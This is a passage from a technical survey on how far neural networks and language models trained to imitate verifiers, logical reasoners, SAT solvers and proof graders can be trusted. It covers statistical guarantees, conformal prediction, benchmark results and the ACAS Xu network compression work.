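OCTAL has to handle any system and any specification. Phan and colleagues' 2017 networks had a much narrower task, which may explain why the networks were far more accurate. Each network handles one machine and one property. It takes only the machine's current state as input and predicts whether the machine will enter an unsafe region within a fixed time.

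One of Phan and colleagues' three benchmarks is a pendulum balancing upright on a moving cart. Its state is an angle and a speed of rotation, and it is unsafe if it leans more than 45 degrees. To label a state, they simulate the pendulum from there for five units of time and record whether it ever leans too far. The system is deterministic, so one simulation is enough. But the simulation checks the state only at separate moments, so they would label a starting state "safe" if the only violation were a brief one between two of those moments. The network therefore copies a very good test that is not a sound verifier.

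The other benchmarks are a two-variable model of a spiking neuron and a seven-variable quadcopter that must not crash. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of ten units each, and training on 20,000 states took less than 20 seconds. The best results came from five networks voting together:

| | Pendulum | Neuron | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of the 10,000 test states | 12.5% | 54.7% | 72.2% |
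| Accuracy | 100% | 99.82% | 99.93% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all test states | 0 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Missed violations, as a share of unsafe test states | 0 | 0.13% | 0.014% |

The published rates are those in the third row. Here the difference from the last row is small because unsafe states were common.

The errors clustered along the border between safe and unsafe states. Phan and colleagues divided the state spaces of the pendulum and the neuron into 400 cells and tested a single network on 10,000 states in each. In most cells it made no errors, but in the neuron's worst cells the rate of missed violations reached 3.8%, about 40 times the network's overall rate of 0.09%. A machine that operates close to its limits would spend much of its time in such cells.

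### Trading missed violations for false alarms

A simple way to reduce missed violations is to lower the network's threshold. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a state normally counts as unsafe if the number is at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 removed all the quadcopter network's missed violations in the test and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But Phan and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 10,000 states on which they measured the result, so the rate of missed violations on new states could be somewhat higher.

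They also retrained the networks in rounds, each time testing a network on 10,000 new states and training it further on the violations it had missed. For the neuron, nine rounds and a total of 31 missed violations were enough. On an independent test set, missed violations fell from 13 to 0, while false alarms rose from 9 to 71.

In a follow-up study, *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) searched harder for errors. As well as testing random states, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the most promising candidates, to look for states that the network misclassified. They also added three benchmarks, including a helicopter model with up to 29 variables, and labeled some of the examples with dReal, a conventional solver whose proofs that a state is safe are sound.

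10,000 random tests had found about 12 missed violations for the neuron network and about 4 for the quadcopter network. The directed search found hundreds or thousands for these two networks and the helicopter network. After five to ten rounds of retraining, it found none.

Phan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this process eventually removes every missed violation. The proof assumes that the search always finds a missed violation if one exists. A search guaranteed to do this would itself be a complete method for verifying the network, and a genetic algorithm has no such guarantee. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's assumptions may be difficult to guarantee in practice.

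### The rule of three

When a test finds no missed violations, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how common they could be. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests produce no misses, the miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

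| Tests without a missed violation | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |
| 3 billion | one in a billion |

If a verifier took one second to label each test, three billion tests would take 95 years.

The limit on missed violations depends on which states are counted. The pendulum's 10,000 test states included about 1,250 unsafe ones, and the voting networks missed none. This result limits missed violations to at most 0.03% of all states, but the limit for unsafe states alone is weaker, at 0.24%, because tests on safe states don't measure how often the networks miss an unsafe one.

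Phan and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals, which work similarly and also apply to tests with some errors. They also use a sequential hypothesis test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For example, to decide whether the rate of missed violations is at most 0.2%, they allow a margin of 0.1 percentage points on either side and compare a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.3%. After 2,300 states without a miss, the results are (0.999/0.997)²³⁰⁰ ≈ 100 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one, and the test accepts the lower rate. Several of their networks passed after exactly 2,300 states.

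Each test has up to a 1% chance of a wrong conclusion when the true rate lies outside the margin. Phan and colleagues ran 126 of these tests in the 2017 study, so one wrong conclusion would not be surprising.

### How such a limit differs from soundness

A statistical guarantee has two levels of probability:

P(the rate of missed violations is at most ε) ≥ 1 − β.

The outer probability accounts for randomness in drawing the test set, and the rate ε applies to future inputs. Soundness involves neither, because it allows no missed violations.

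More random testing is not a practical way to close this gap. Suppose a system has a million equally likely states. Ruling out even one missed violation with 95% confidence would take about three million random tests, whereas checking every state once would take one million and give certainty. In a continuous state space, the states with missed violations can form a region so small that random tests will almost never land in it.

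The calculation also assumes that the test states come from the same distribution as the states the copy will meet in use. In the 2018 study, accuracy changed when the distribution did. Phan and colleagues estimated which states each machine would visit, then trained networks partly on those states and tested them only on those. The powertrain network's accuracy was 100%, up from 96.7% with training and testing on evenly spread states. The cruise controller network's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 99.14%, about 17 times as many errors.

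Independence can also fail, because a machine's state is usually close to its state a tenth of a second earlier. A monitor that misses a violation once may well miss it again on the next query, so ten queries a second don't provide ten independent chances to catch it.

Finally, the limit doesn't apply if someone chooses the inputs for their effect on the copy. The genetic algorithm found so many missed violations because it didn't draw states at random. A program that optimises designs against the copy has a similar effect.

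### Conformal prediction

A single error rate for the whole copy gives no warning about which of its verdicts are doubtful. Nicola Paoletti, who worked on both of the studies by Phan and colleagues, later helped to develop neural predictive monitoring, which adds such warnings. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a network's output into a set of plausible answers. Cairoli and colleagues describe the procedure for a network that classifies states as safe or unsafe:

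1. Set aside some labelled states for calibration, and don't train on them.
2. Give each calibration state a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. For a new state, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct.
4. Reject a label if at most a share ε of the calibration states had scores as high as that.

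Suppose there are 999 calibration states and the network assigns a new state a 97% probability of being safe. The label "safe" then has a score of 0.03, and "unsafe" has a score of 0.97. If 100 calibration states scored above 0.03 and four scored above 0.97, the shares are about 10% for "safe" and 0.5% for "unsafe". With ε = 1%, the procedure rejects "unsafe" and keeps "safe". With ε = 0.1%, it keeps both labels, so the network's answer is too uncertain to use.

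The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε however poor the network is, although a poor network will often produce sets that contain both labels. As with the rule of three, a smaller ε requires more calibration states. With 999 calibration states, the smallest possible share is about one in 1,000, so the procedure can hardly ever reject a label if ε is much smaller than that. An error rate of one in a million would take about a million calibration states.

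This guarantee averages over all states, so it can hide the errors that matter for safety. If 1% of states are unsafe and ε is 1%, a monitor could label every state "safe" and still satisfy the guarantee. To prevent this, Cairoli and colleagues recommend a version that calibrates each label separately. For the label "unsafe", it uses only calibration states that are truly unsafe. The procedure then wrongly rejects "unsafe" for at most a fraction ε of unsafe states.

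The same method works for networks that predict a numerical score, such as the clearance between a vehicle and an obstacle. If the calibration errors were below 0.2 metres in 99% of cases, a predicted clearance of 0.3 metres becomes a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and the monitor can report that the vehicle will avoid the obstacle. A prediction of 0.1 metres gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, which includes a collision, so the monitor can't report that the vehicle is safe. The first verdict still isn't sound, because the error stays below 0.2 metres for only about 99% of inputs.

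Cairoli and colleagues also train a second, simple classifier to reject the monitor's predictions when they are probably wrong. A machine could switch to a failsafe mode when the classifier rejects a prediction, and developers can label the rejected states and add them to the training set. But this classifier also learns from examples, so it can accept a wrong prediction.

The guarantee requires the calibration states and the new state to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent random states meet this condition, but Cairoli and colleagues point out that successive states of a moving machine don't. They cite adaptations for sequences, and others for cases where the distribution of inputs has changed. The methods for changed distributions give more weight to calibration states that are more common under the new distribution, which requires knowing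 or estimating how much more common each state has become. These methods can't help with kinds of states that the calibration set doesn't contain.

Other researchers have continued this work in papers such as *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) and *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025). The 2025 paper cites a 2024 method designed to remain valid when the distribution changes.

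### DeepReach

Some networks approximate a verifier's output without being trained on its verdicts. In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, a neural version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis gives each state a value equal to the smallest clearance from danger that the machine will have if it steers as well as possible. If the value is zero or less, even perfect steering can't prevent a collision.

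The values satisfy a differential equation, which conventional programs solve on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each variable, a three-car system with nine variables needs 10¹⁸ points. DeepReach instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at sampled points, so it needs neither a grid nor labels. Although the network isn't strictly a learned copy, it too may give a dangerous state a positive value, because it satisfies the equation only approximately.

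Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, derive a statistical guarantee for such networks. They draw N random states from the region that the network considers safe, simulate the machine from each under the network's own steering, and count the number of failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the region is at most ε if

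Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true share were ε. With k = 0, only (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, and β = 0.05 gives the rule of three.

The formula comes from *scenario optimisation*, a method that replaces a requirement on all possible situations with the same requirement on a random sample of them. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction gives the same limit.

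The number of simulations grows surprisingly slowly as the required confidence rises. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible, yet this only raises the number from the rule of three's 3/ε to about 37/ε. Lowering ε has a larger effect, because a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many simulations.

The three-car experiment used about 3.7 million simulations. A region in which no simulation failed could be certified with a volume of 0.56 and at most 0.001% of it unsafe. Tolerating some failures increased the certifiable volume to 0.81 but raised the limit on the unsafe share to 0.026%. A user may reasonably prefer the larger region, but it contains states from which simulations ended in collisions.

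The method can also show that a network isn't good enough. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any region as at most 0.01% unsafe. They then retrained the network on simulation results, weighting errors that made a state look too safe 1,000 times as heavily as errors that made it look too dangerous, and could certify a region with a volume of 0.19. The guarantee still relies on the simulator, and they leave worst-case disturbances, such as the strongest possible gust of wind, to future work.

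### Guarantees during operation

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use such guarantees in *From Global to Local* to decide when a machine should rely on a learned controller. They test this in a simulated race where one drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate. Twelve variables describe the two drones' positions and velocities.

They first simulate 158 pairs of neighbouring starting states and record how far the two paths in each pair drift apart. They certify a state only if its path would still succeed after allowing for the largest drift they observed. Near the edge of the certified region, the program runs more simulations during the flight to see whether it can extend the region. The learned controller flies the drone inside the certified region. Outside it, a conventional controller that plans by simulating many possible paths takes over and tries to steer the drone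 back.

In 500 simulated races, this combination succeeded more often than either controller alone. But the guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 10%, with 99.9% confidence. Smith and colleagues chose 10% because a lower limit would have required more simulations than the program could complete in time during the flight. Their formula requires about 158,000 simulations for a limit of 0.01%, compared with 158 for 10%.

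They also state that the limit applies to the states they sampled, "not the closed-loop runtime distribution". The states that arise during a race depend on how both drones have flown so far, and a controller can repeatedly steer its drone into situations that were rare in the sample.

The extra checks also use up much of the time that a learned controller is supposed to save. The drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds, and the full procedure took an average of 126 milliseconds per step on a powerful desktop computer.

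## Networks trained to imitate provers and logical reasoners

A network that monitors a pendulum or a drone must separate safe from unsafe states in a continuous space, where small errors are almost unavoidable. Logic problems are discrete, so a network can solve every problem up to a given size correctly. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces such a network. They chose a logic so simple that they could first construct a perfect network by hand.

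### SimpleLogic

Each problem in this logic, SimpleLogic, has some facts, some if–then rules and a query. For example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tall.
- Rules: If kind and tall, then calm. If calm, then brave. If rich, then proud.

"Alice is brave" follows in two steps, but "Alice is proud" doesn't follow. The rules contain no "or" or "not", so a program can answer every query by forward chaining. It looks for rules whose conditions it has already established, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. This takes only polynomial time. SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and at most 120 rules, and need at most six steps.

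Zhang and colleagues proved that an n-layer version of BERT, an early language model, can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs up to n − 2 steps. In their construction, the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. They built this network with BERT's standard 12 layers, and it made no errors.

They then trained ordinary BERT networks on problems from two random generators. The "rule-first" generator draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them. The "label-first" generator decides at random which adjectives should be true, then draws facts and rules that agree with that choice. Both generators can produce every problem in SimpleLogic and differ only in how often they produce each one.

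| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

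BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the generator that produced its training data. On problems from the other generator, its accuracy fell as low as 53%, where guessing would score about 50%. Training on both generators didn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues slightly modified the label-first generator so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on five-step problems fell to 55.6%. Forward chaining works equally well on all these problems, so BERT can't have learned it.

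### Counting the rules

Adding a rule can make new conclusions follow without invalidating any old ones, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rule-first data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A network can therefore use the number of rules to guess the answer without doing any deduction, but the exact relationship between the two differs between generators.

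To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues filtered the rule-first data so that half the answers were "yes" at every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original network scored 95.5% on the unfiltered data and 88.3% on the filtered data, so it had relied partly on the cue. A network trained on the filtered data scored 68.1% on six-step label-first problems, up from 57.3%, but it still hadn't learned to reason correctly.

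Removing every such cue is impractical. If a share q of the problems in a group have the answer "yes", balancing the group means discarding the surplus "yes" problems. To keep the group the same size, the generator has to produce at least 1/(2(1 − q)) times as many problems. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes", which requires about five times as many. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose facts and rules also had an average length within a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Balancing these two groups requires 20 and 56 times as many problems, respectively. There may be countless other cues that nobody has thought of.

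This argument doesn't rule out a training set that would work. BERT is small by current standards, and it had to answer without writing out any steps. But the failure is striking because none of the obstacles from complexity theory apply. SimpleLogic is easy to decide, the generators can produce every problem in it, and there are weights that would make the network Zhang and colleagues trained answer every problem correctly.

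### RuleTaker

Two years earlier, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Clark and colleagues trained transformers called RuleTakers on artificial facts and rules written as English sentences. Accuracy was 99%, and it stayed above 95% on problems that needed substantially longer chains of deduction than those in training. The networks also did well on two sets of rules written by people. Clark and colleagues called them limited "soft theorem provers".

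They didn't claim strict soundness, but Zhang and colleagues cite their study as an example of the view that networks can learn to imitate correct reasoning reliably. High accuracy on problems from one generator is weak support for that view, because BERT also achieved it on SimpleLogic with a method that failed on problems from other generators. The results on human-written rules are better evidence, although two sets of rules cover very few of the possible cases.

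Randomly generated rules may also be too easy. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's language can express any SAT formula with three literals per clause, and builds harder test problems from hard random formulas. A network that is always correct on the full language would therefore face the same size limits as a network that solves SAT.

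### Copying a solver's steps

A network trained only on verdicts can learn to reach them in any way that fits the examples. Training on a solver's intermediate steps gives it much more guidance. In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model called LoGiPT on the reasoning steps of conventional deductive solvers.

The usual alternative at the time was for a language model to translate a question into a formal language and pass it to a solver, which gave no answer if the translation contained a syntax error. LoGiPT avoids this by working through the steps itself. It outperformed such combinations on two public collections of deduction problems, and also outperformed GPT-4 prompted with a few examples. But in a safety check, a missing answer only costs effort, whereas a wrong step in LoGiPT's reasoning can produce a wrong verdict. (The solver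 can also give a wrong verdict if the translation is valid but has the wrong meaning.)

Pan and colleagues trained transformers on written-out SAT searches and also constructed one directly, so a trained copy of the search can be compared with a constructed one. They proved that, for any limit on the number of variables and clauses, some seven-layer transformer correctly decides every formula within the limit that has three literals per clause. Like the trained networks, it writes out its search step by step. The one they built made no errors on 102,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables. With 20 variables, the worst case could take 42 million steps, but no test formula needed more than about 500.

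The trained networks gave the right verdict on 99.1% to 99.9% of formulas with 11 to 15 variables, the sizes used in training. Their steps were less reliable. In one test on formulas from a generator not used in training, 99.8% of the verdicts were right but only 86% of the searches were valid throughout, so in about one case in seven the network reached the right verdict through at least one invalid step. The verdicts quickly became unreliable on formulas larger than those in training.

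Training a network to copy proof steps doesn't always help it on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated 23 million logical statements, each with a proof or disproof, in the language of the proof checker Lean. They trained some models to give only the verdict and others to write the proof first. The models learned from statements with shorter proofs and were tested on statements with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped on varied collections of statements. On pigeonhole problems, which are all similar but need very long proofs, it lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

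This result is less bad for soundness than it looks. Models trained on proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts of both kinds, and much of their lost accuracy on problems with long proofs came from unfinished proofs, which amount to "unknown" rather than a wrong verdict. However, when Tong and colleagues replayed the proofs in Lean, they too found some that reached the right verdict through invalid steps.

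Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, find that long searches cause trouble partly because the network has to collect information scattered through the text. If it retrieves each item correctly with probability r, it gets all k items right with probability about rᵏ. With r = 99%, that is 90% for ten items and 37% for a hundred. Gathering the information in one place before each decision largely solves this.

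The text also records how the search reached its current state, which should make no difference. Whether a partial assignment contradicts the formula depends only on the assignment and the formula, but the trained transformers sometimes made different decisions in the same state when the histories differed. Phua and colleagues prevented this by blocking the transformers' access to earlier decisions, so that identical states always led to identical decisions.

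These decisions can still be wrong. If the network backtracks too early, it may abandon the only branch that contains a solution. If the search then ends in "unsat", it has missed a violation. Phua and colleagues tested SAT search only on satisfiable formulas, so their results don't show how often an "unsat" verdict would be right.

### General-purpose language models on SAT

People now also use general-purpose language models to answer verification questions. These models learned mainly from ordinary text and code, so they aren't strictly learned copies of verifiers, but they can be used for the same purpose. They have improved so quickly that many published scores are already out of date.

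*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on random formulas with at most ten variables. Near the threshold where random formulas are hardest, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others solved only about 10%. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did much better, and its reasoning often resembled a search with backtracking.

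Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, much like NeuroSAT's training pairs. They counted a pair as solved only if both answers were right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but solves no pairs, and most of the models were heavily biased towards that answer. GPT-5 solved 79% of the pairs with 25 variables and 35% of those with 50, although only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished in time. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different series of SAT problems, on which GPT-5 Pro made no errors up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most other models failed from the third level on.

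The old scores are poor evidence about what current models can do, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and its successors are much stronger. Models that can help prove VP ≠ VNP may well handle 50-variable formulas easily, and they can also write and run a conventional SAT solver.

However, a model can reason well without being sound. In verification, a procedure is either sound or not, so Hazra and colleagues use the term more loosely when they credit R1 with a "higher degree of soundness". Pan and colleagues designed a transformer by hand that only decides small SAT formulas, but a proof shows that it answers every formula within its size limit correctly. No one has such a proof for a frontier model's verdicts on 20-variable formulas, even though frontier models can discover new mathematics.

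### Predicting whether a program is correct

Suppose a C program starts with a non-negative whole number x and repeatedly subtracts 2 until x is exactly zero. If x is odd, it eventually reaches 1, and subtracting 2 again makes it wrap round to the largest number the variable can hold. That number is also odd, so x never reaches zero and the program runs forever. The model Mistral Large 3 identified the wrap-around but wrongly concluded that x must eventually reach zero.

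This program is one of 500 verification tasks that *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) took from the 2025 software verification competition, SV-COMP. The property holds in half the tasks. All 14 models tested were better at confirming that a property holds than at detecting a violation, and four detected fewer than half the violations. On SAT formulas, by contrast, most models tend to answer "satisfiable", so the typical error would be a false alarm.

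The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly judged 98.3% of the tasks where the property holds and 92.0% of those with a violation. On programs of 101 to 200 lines, it detected only 77.7% of violations. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, so they might do considerably better in normal use. Bayer and colleagues also counted unreadable or unfinished answers as errors, so the rate of missed violations may be slightly below 8%.

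A second language model sorted 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of cases, the first model had missed the unusual input that triggers the fault. In 27%, it had found the bug but then concluded that it was harmless.

When a program can run forever, a model could also describe the inputs that cause this, such as "x is odd". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) argues that such a description is simpler and easier to interpret than the formal evidence SV-COMP requires. Users could check this description, but they would not get one when the model predicts that a program always terminates.

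Bayer and colleagues then tried distilling a verifier's reasoning into Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They ran Soteria, a tool that analyses a program for all possible inputs at once, on ordinary open-source code and trained the model on 3,208 records of bugs it had found. With extended reasoning turned on, the share of violations the model detected rose from 49.4% to 67.3%. Training on the same programs without Soteria's records lowered it to 40.2%. Detection also improved for kinds of error that Soteria doesn't look for, which suggests the model learned something general about how programs behave. But the model trained on Soteria's records missed 23% of violations even on tasks where it gave a readable answer.

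### Language models and conventional verifiers on the same programs

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, gave language models a more structured method. Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that don't depend on others and has the model summarise each in plain language. A summary may state, for example, that a pointer "must not have been previously freed". The model then uses these summaries to check any function that calls the summarised ones, much as a conventional verifier uses formal specifications.

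The NLForge evaluation used 2,786 memory-safety and related tasks from SV-COMP 2026, of which 1,266 contain a violation and 1,520 don't. The last column of the table below applies the competition's scoring to the totals: 2 points for a correct "safe" verdict, 1 for a correctly reported bug, −16 for a false alarm, −32 for a missed violation and 0 for "unknown".

| | Missed violations | False alarms | Unknown | Score |
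|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 0 | −2,198 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 0 | −5,279 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 | 3,904 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 | 3,682 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 | 3,162 |

Only 4 of Sonnet's 1,170 "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 2 of 1,265 for the conventional verifier Symbiotic and 165 of 1,455 (11%) for GPT-5.4. But Sonnet raised false alarms on 23% of the safe programs, and two-thirds of the tasks were relatively simple synthetic tests. On the tasks about data structures, which require more reasoning about memory, its false-alarm rate was 44%.

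The models gave a definite verdict on every task, whereas the conventional verifiers answered "unknown" when they couldn't settle one. This accounts for much of the difference in scores. If one of NLForge's summaries wrongly leaves out a condition, the check of every function that relies on that summary may also be wrong. Li and Song conclude that language models are useful for finding bugs and deciding which to examine first, but can't yet replace a sound verifier.

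Sonnet mostly raised false alarms, while the models in Bayer and colleagues' study mostly missed violations. The two studies used different models, instructions and tasks, so it's hard to tell what caused the difference. Still, a developer can't assume that a language model will keep erring in the safe direction when the instructions or the programs change.

### Judging proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which formal checkers can't process directly. Researchers therefore use language models to judge these proofs, often to select the best of many attempts. A model that accepts a wrong proof makes the same kind of error as a verifier that misses a violation.

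*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that the best models of 2025 agreed with human graders on more than 90% of the proofs in one benchmark. The researchers then had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so it judged about 85% of the proofs correctly even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

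There were 24 attempts per problem. If each wrong proof independently has a 7/48 chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 24 gets through is

1 − (41/48)²⁴ ≈ 98%.

As with designs optimised against a learned copy, generating more attempts makes a wrong acceptance more likely.

Style can mislead these judges. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader based on OpenAI's o3 that gave too much credit to proofs with a polished structure and technical vocabulary, and often treated fatal gaps as minor omissions.

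The wording of a problem can also mislead language models that grade proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the attempted proofs zero, but language models rewarded them. A sound judge would never accept a proof of a false statement, however the question was worded. Another problem was partly false, and a solver correctly pointed this out. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview called the solver's insight superior to the flawed problem statement, but still took off a tenth of the marks because the problem had "likely expected" a proof.

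Requiring several judges to agree reduces wrong acceptances but doesn't eliminate them. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models judge 1,000 olympiad proofs, with a correct proof and a marking guide to help them. Under the strictest rules, which required all three to accept a proof, precision reached 85.5%, so human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. The judges probably share some weaknesses, because all three would rarely accept the same wrong proof if their errors were independent.

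More expensive judges might not do much better. In a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three inexpensive models agreed with human graders about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

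## The neural compression of an aircraft collision-avoidance table

All the copies so far come from laboratory experiments. The closest thing to field evidence comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers have tried to compress its advice into neural networks small enough for an aircraft's computer. The networks are prototypes, but the system they were trained to copy flew in tests on a NASA aircraft in 2014.

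### The table and its copy

ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five advisories each second: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. It looks up the advisory in a table, using seven numbers that describe the situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million states, or combinations of these numbers, and a score for each advisory in each state.

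Engineers compute the scores in advance by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for updating the score Q of advisory a in state s as

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A program repeats the update for every state until the scores settle. The reward penalises alerts and reversals of direction as well as near collisions, so the table allows a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer unnecessary turns.

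The teacher is therefore an optimised policy, not a verifier, and it never certifies that an encounter is safe. ACAS Xu is relevant to soundness only by analogy. Its network closely matches an exhaustive computation on average, but people need it to be safe every time. The teacher's advice was also open to doubt, since Symbolaris' *Case Study* of the wider ACAS X family found situations where the system's advice conflicted with a theorem about safe manoeuvres.

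The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but it must be below about 120 megabytes to run on older aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained a network that takes up only 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the original, and gives the table's advisory in 98% of states. Training for a small average error in the scores preserved only 72–74% of the turn advisories, because the best two advisories often have similar scores. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the best advisory raised this to 90–94%. But the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each covering one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

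In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the rate of near collisions was 1.472 per 10,000 with the table and 1.451 with the final networks. This small difference could be due to chance. In some encounters the networks avoided a near collision that the table did not, in one case by alerting seven seconds earlier.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found a much larger gap when they compared five of the 45 networks with tables state by state. The networks matched the tables on 92–99% of the states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of those where it was a turn. However, their five tables each had almost 90 million states, far more than the table Julian and colleagues describe, so part of the gap may come from a difference between versions.

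### Checking one output at a time

Early attempts to verify the networks checked properties of a single output. The best known is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units that compute max(0, x), so each unit is either "on" and passes x through, or "off" and outputs zero. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts with a standard method for linear equations and inequalities, and lets units temporarily break the max(0, x) rule. It then repairs them one by one, and tries "on" and "off" separately only for units that keep breaking the rule. As when a SAT formula encodes a bug, Reluplex searches for a violation, and the property holds if none exists.

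Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two require that a network never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved each for 42 networks. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex reached a result on this property for 36 networks and found violations in 35. The researchers later judged the violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

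Under the eighth property, a drone that is far above or below the intruder and has just received "weak left" should next receive either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither advisory and disagreed with the table, so this is a definite compression error. Boniol and colleagues later confirmed that the property holds throughout their version of the table.

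They also found that four of the ten properties, including some that Katz and colleagues had proved for networks, fail on at least one of their five tables. A network can therefore satisfy a property that the table it was trained on violates, so proving the property doesn't show that the network is faithful to the table.

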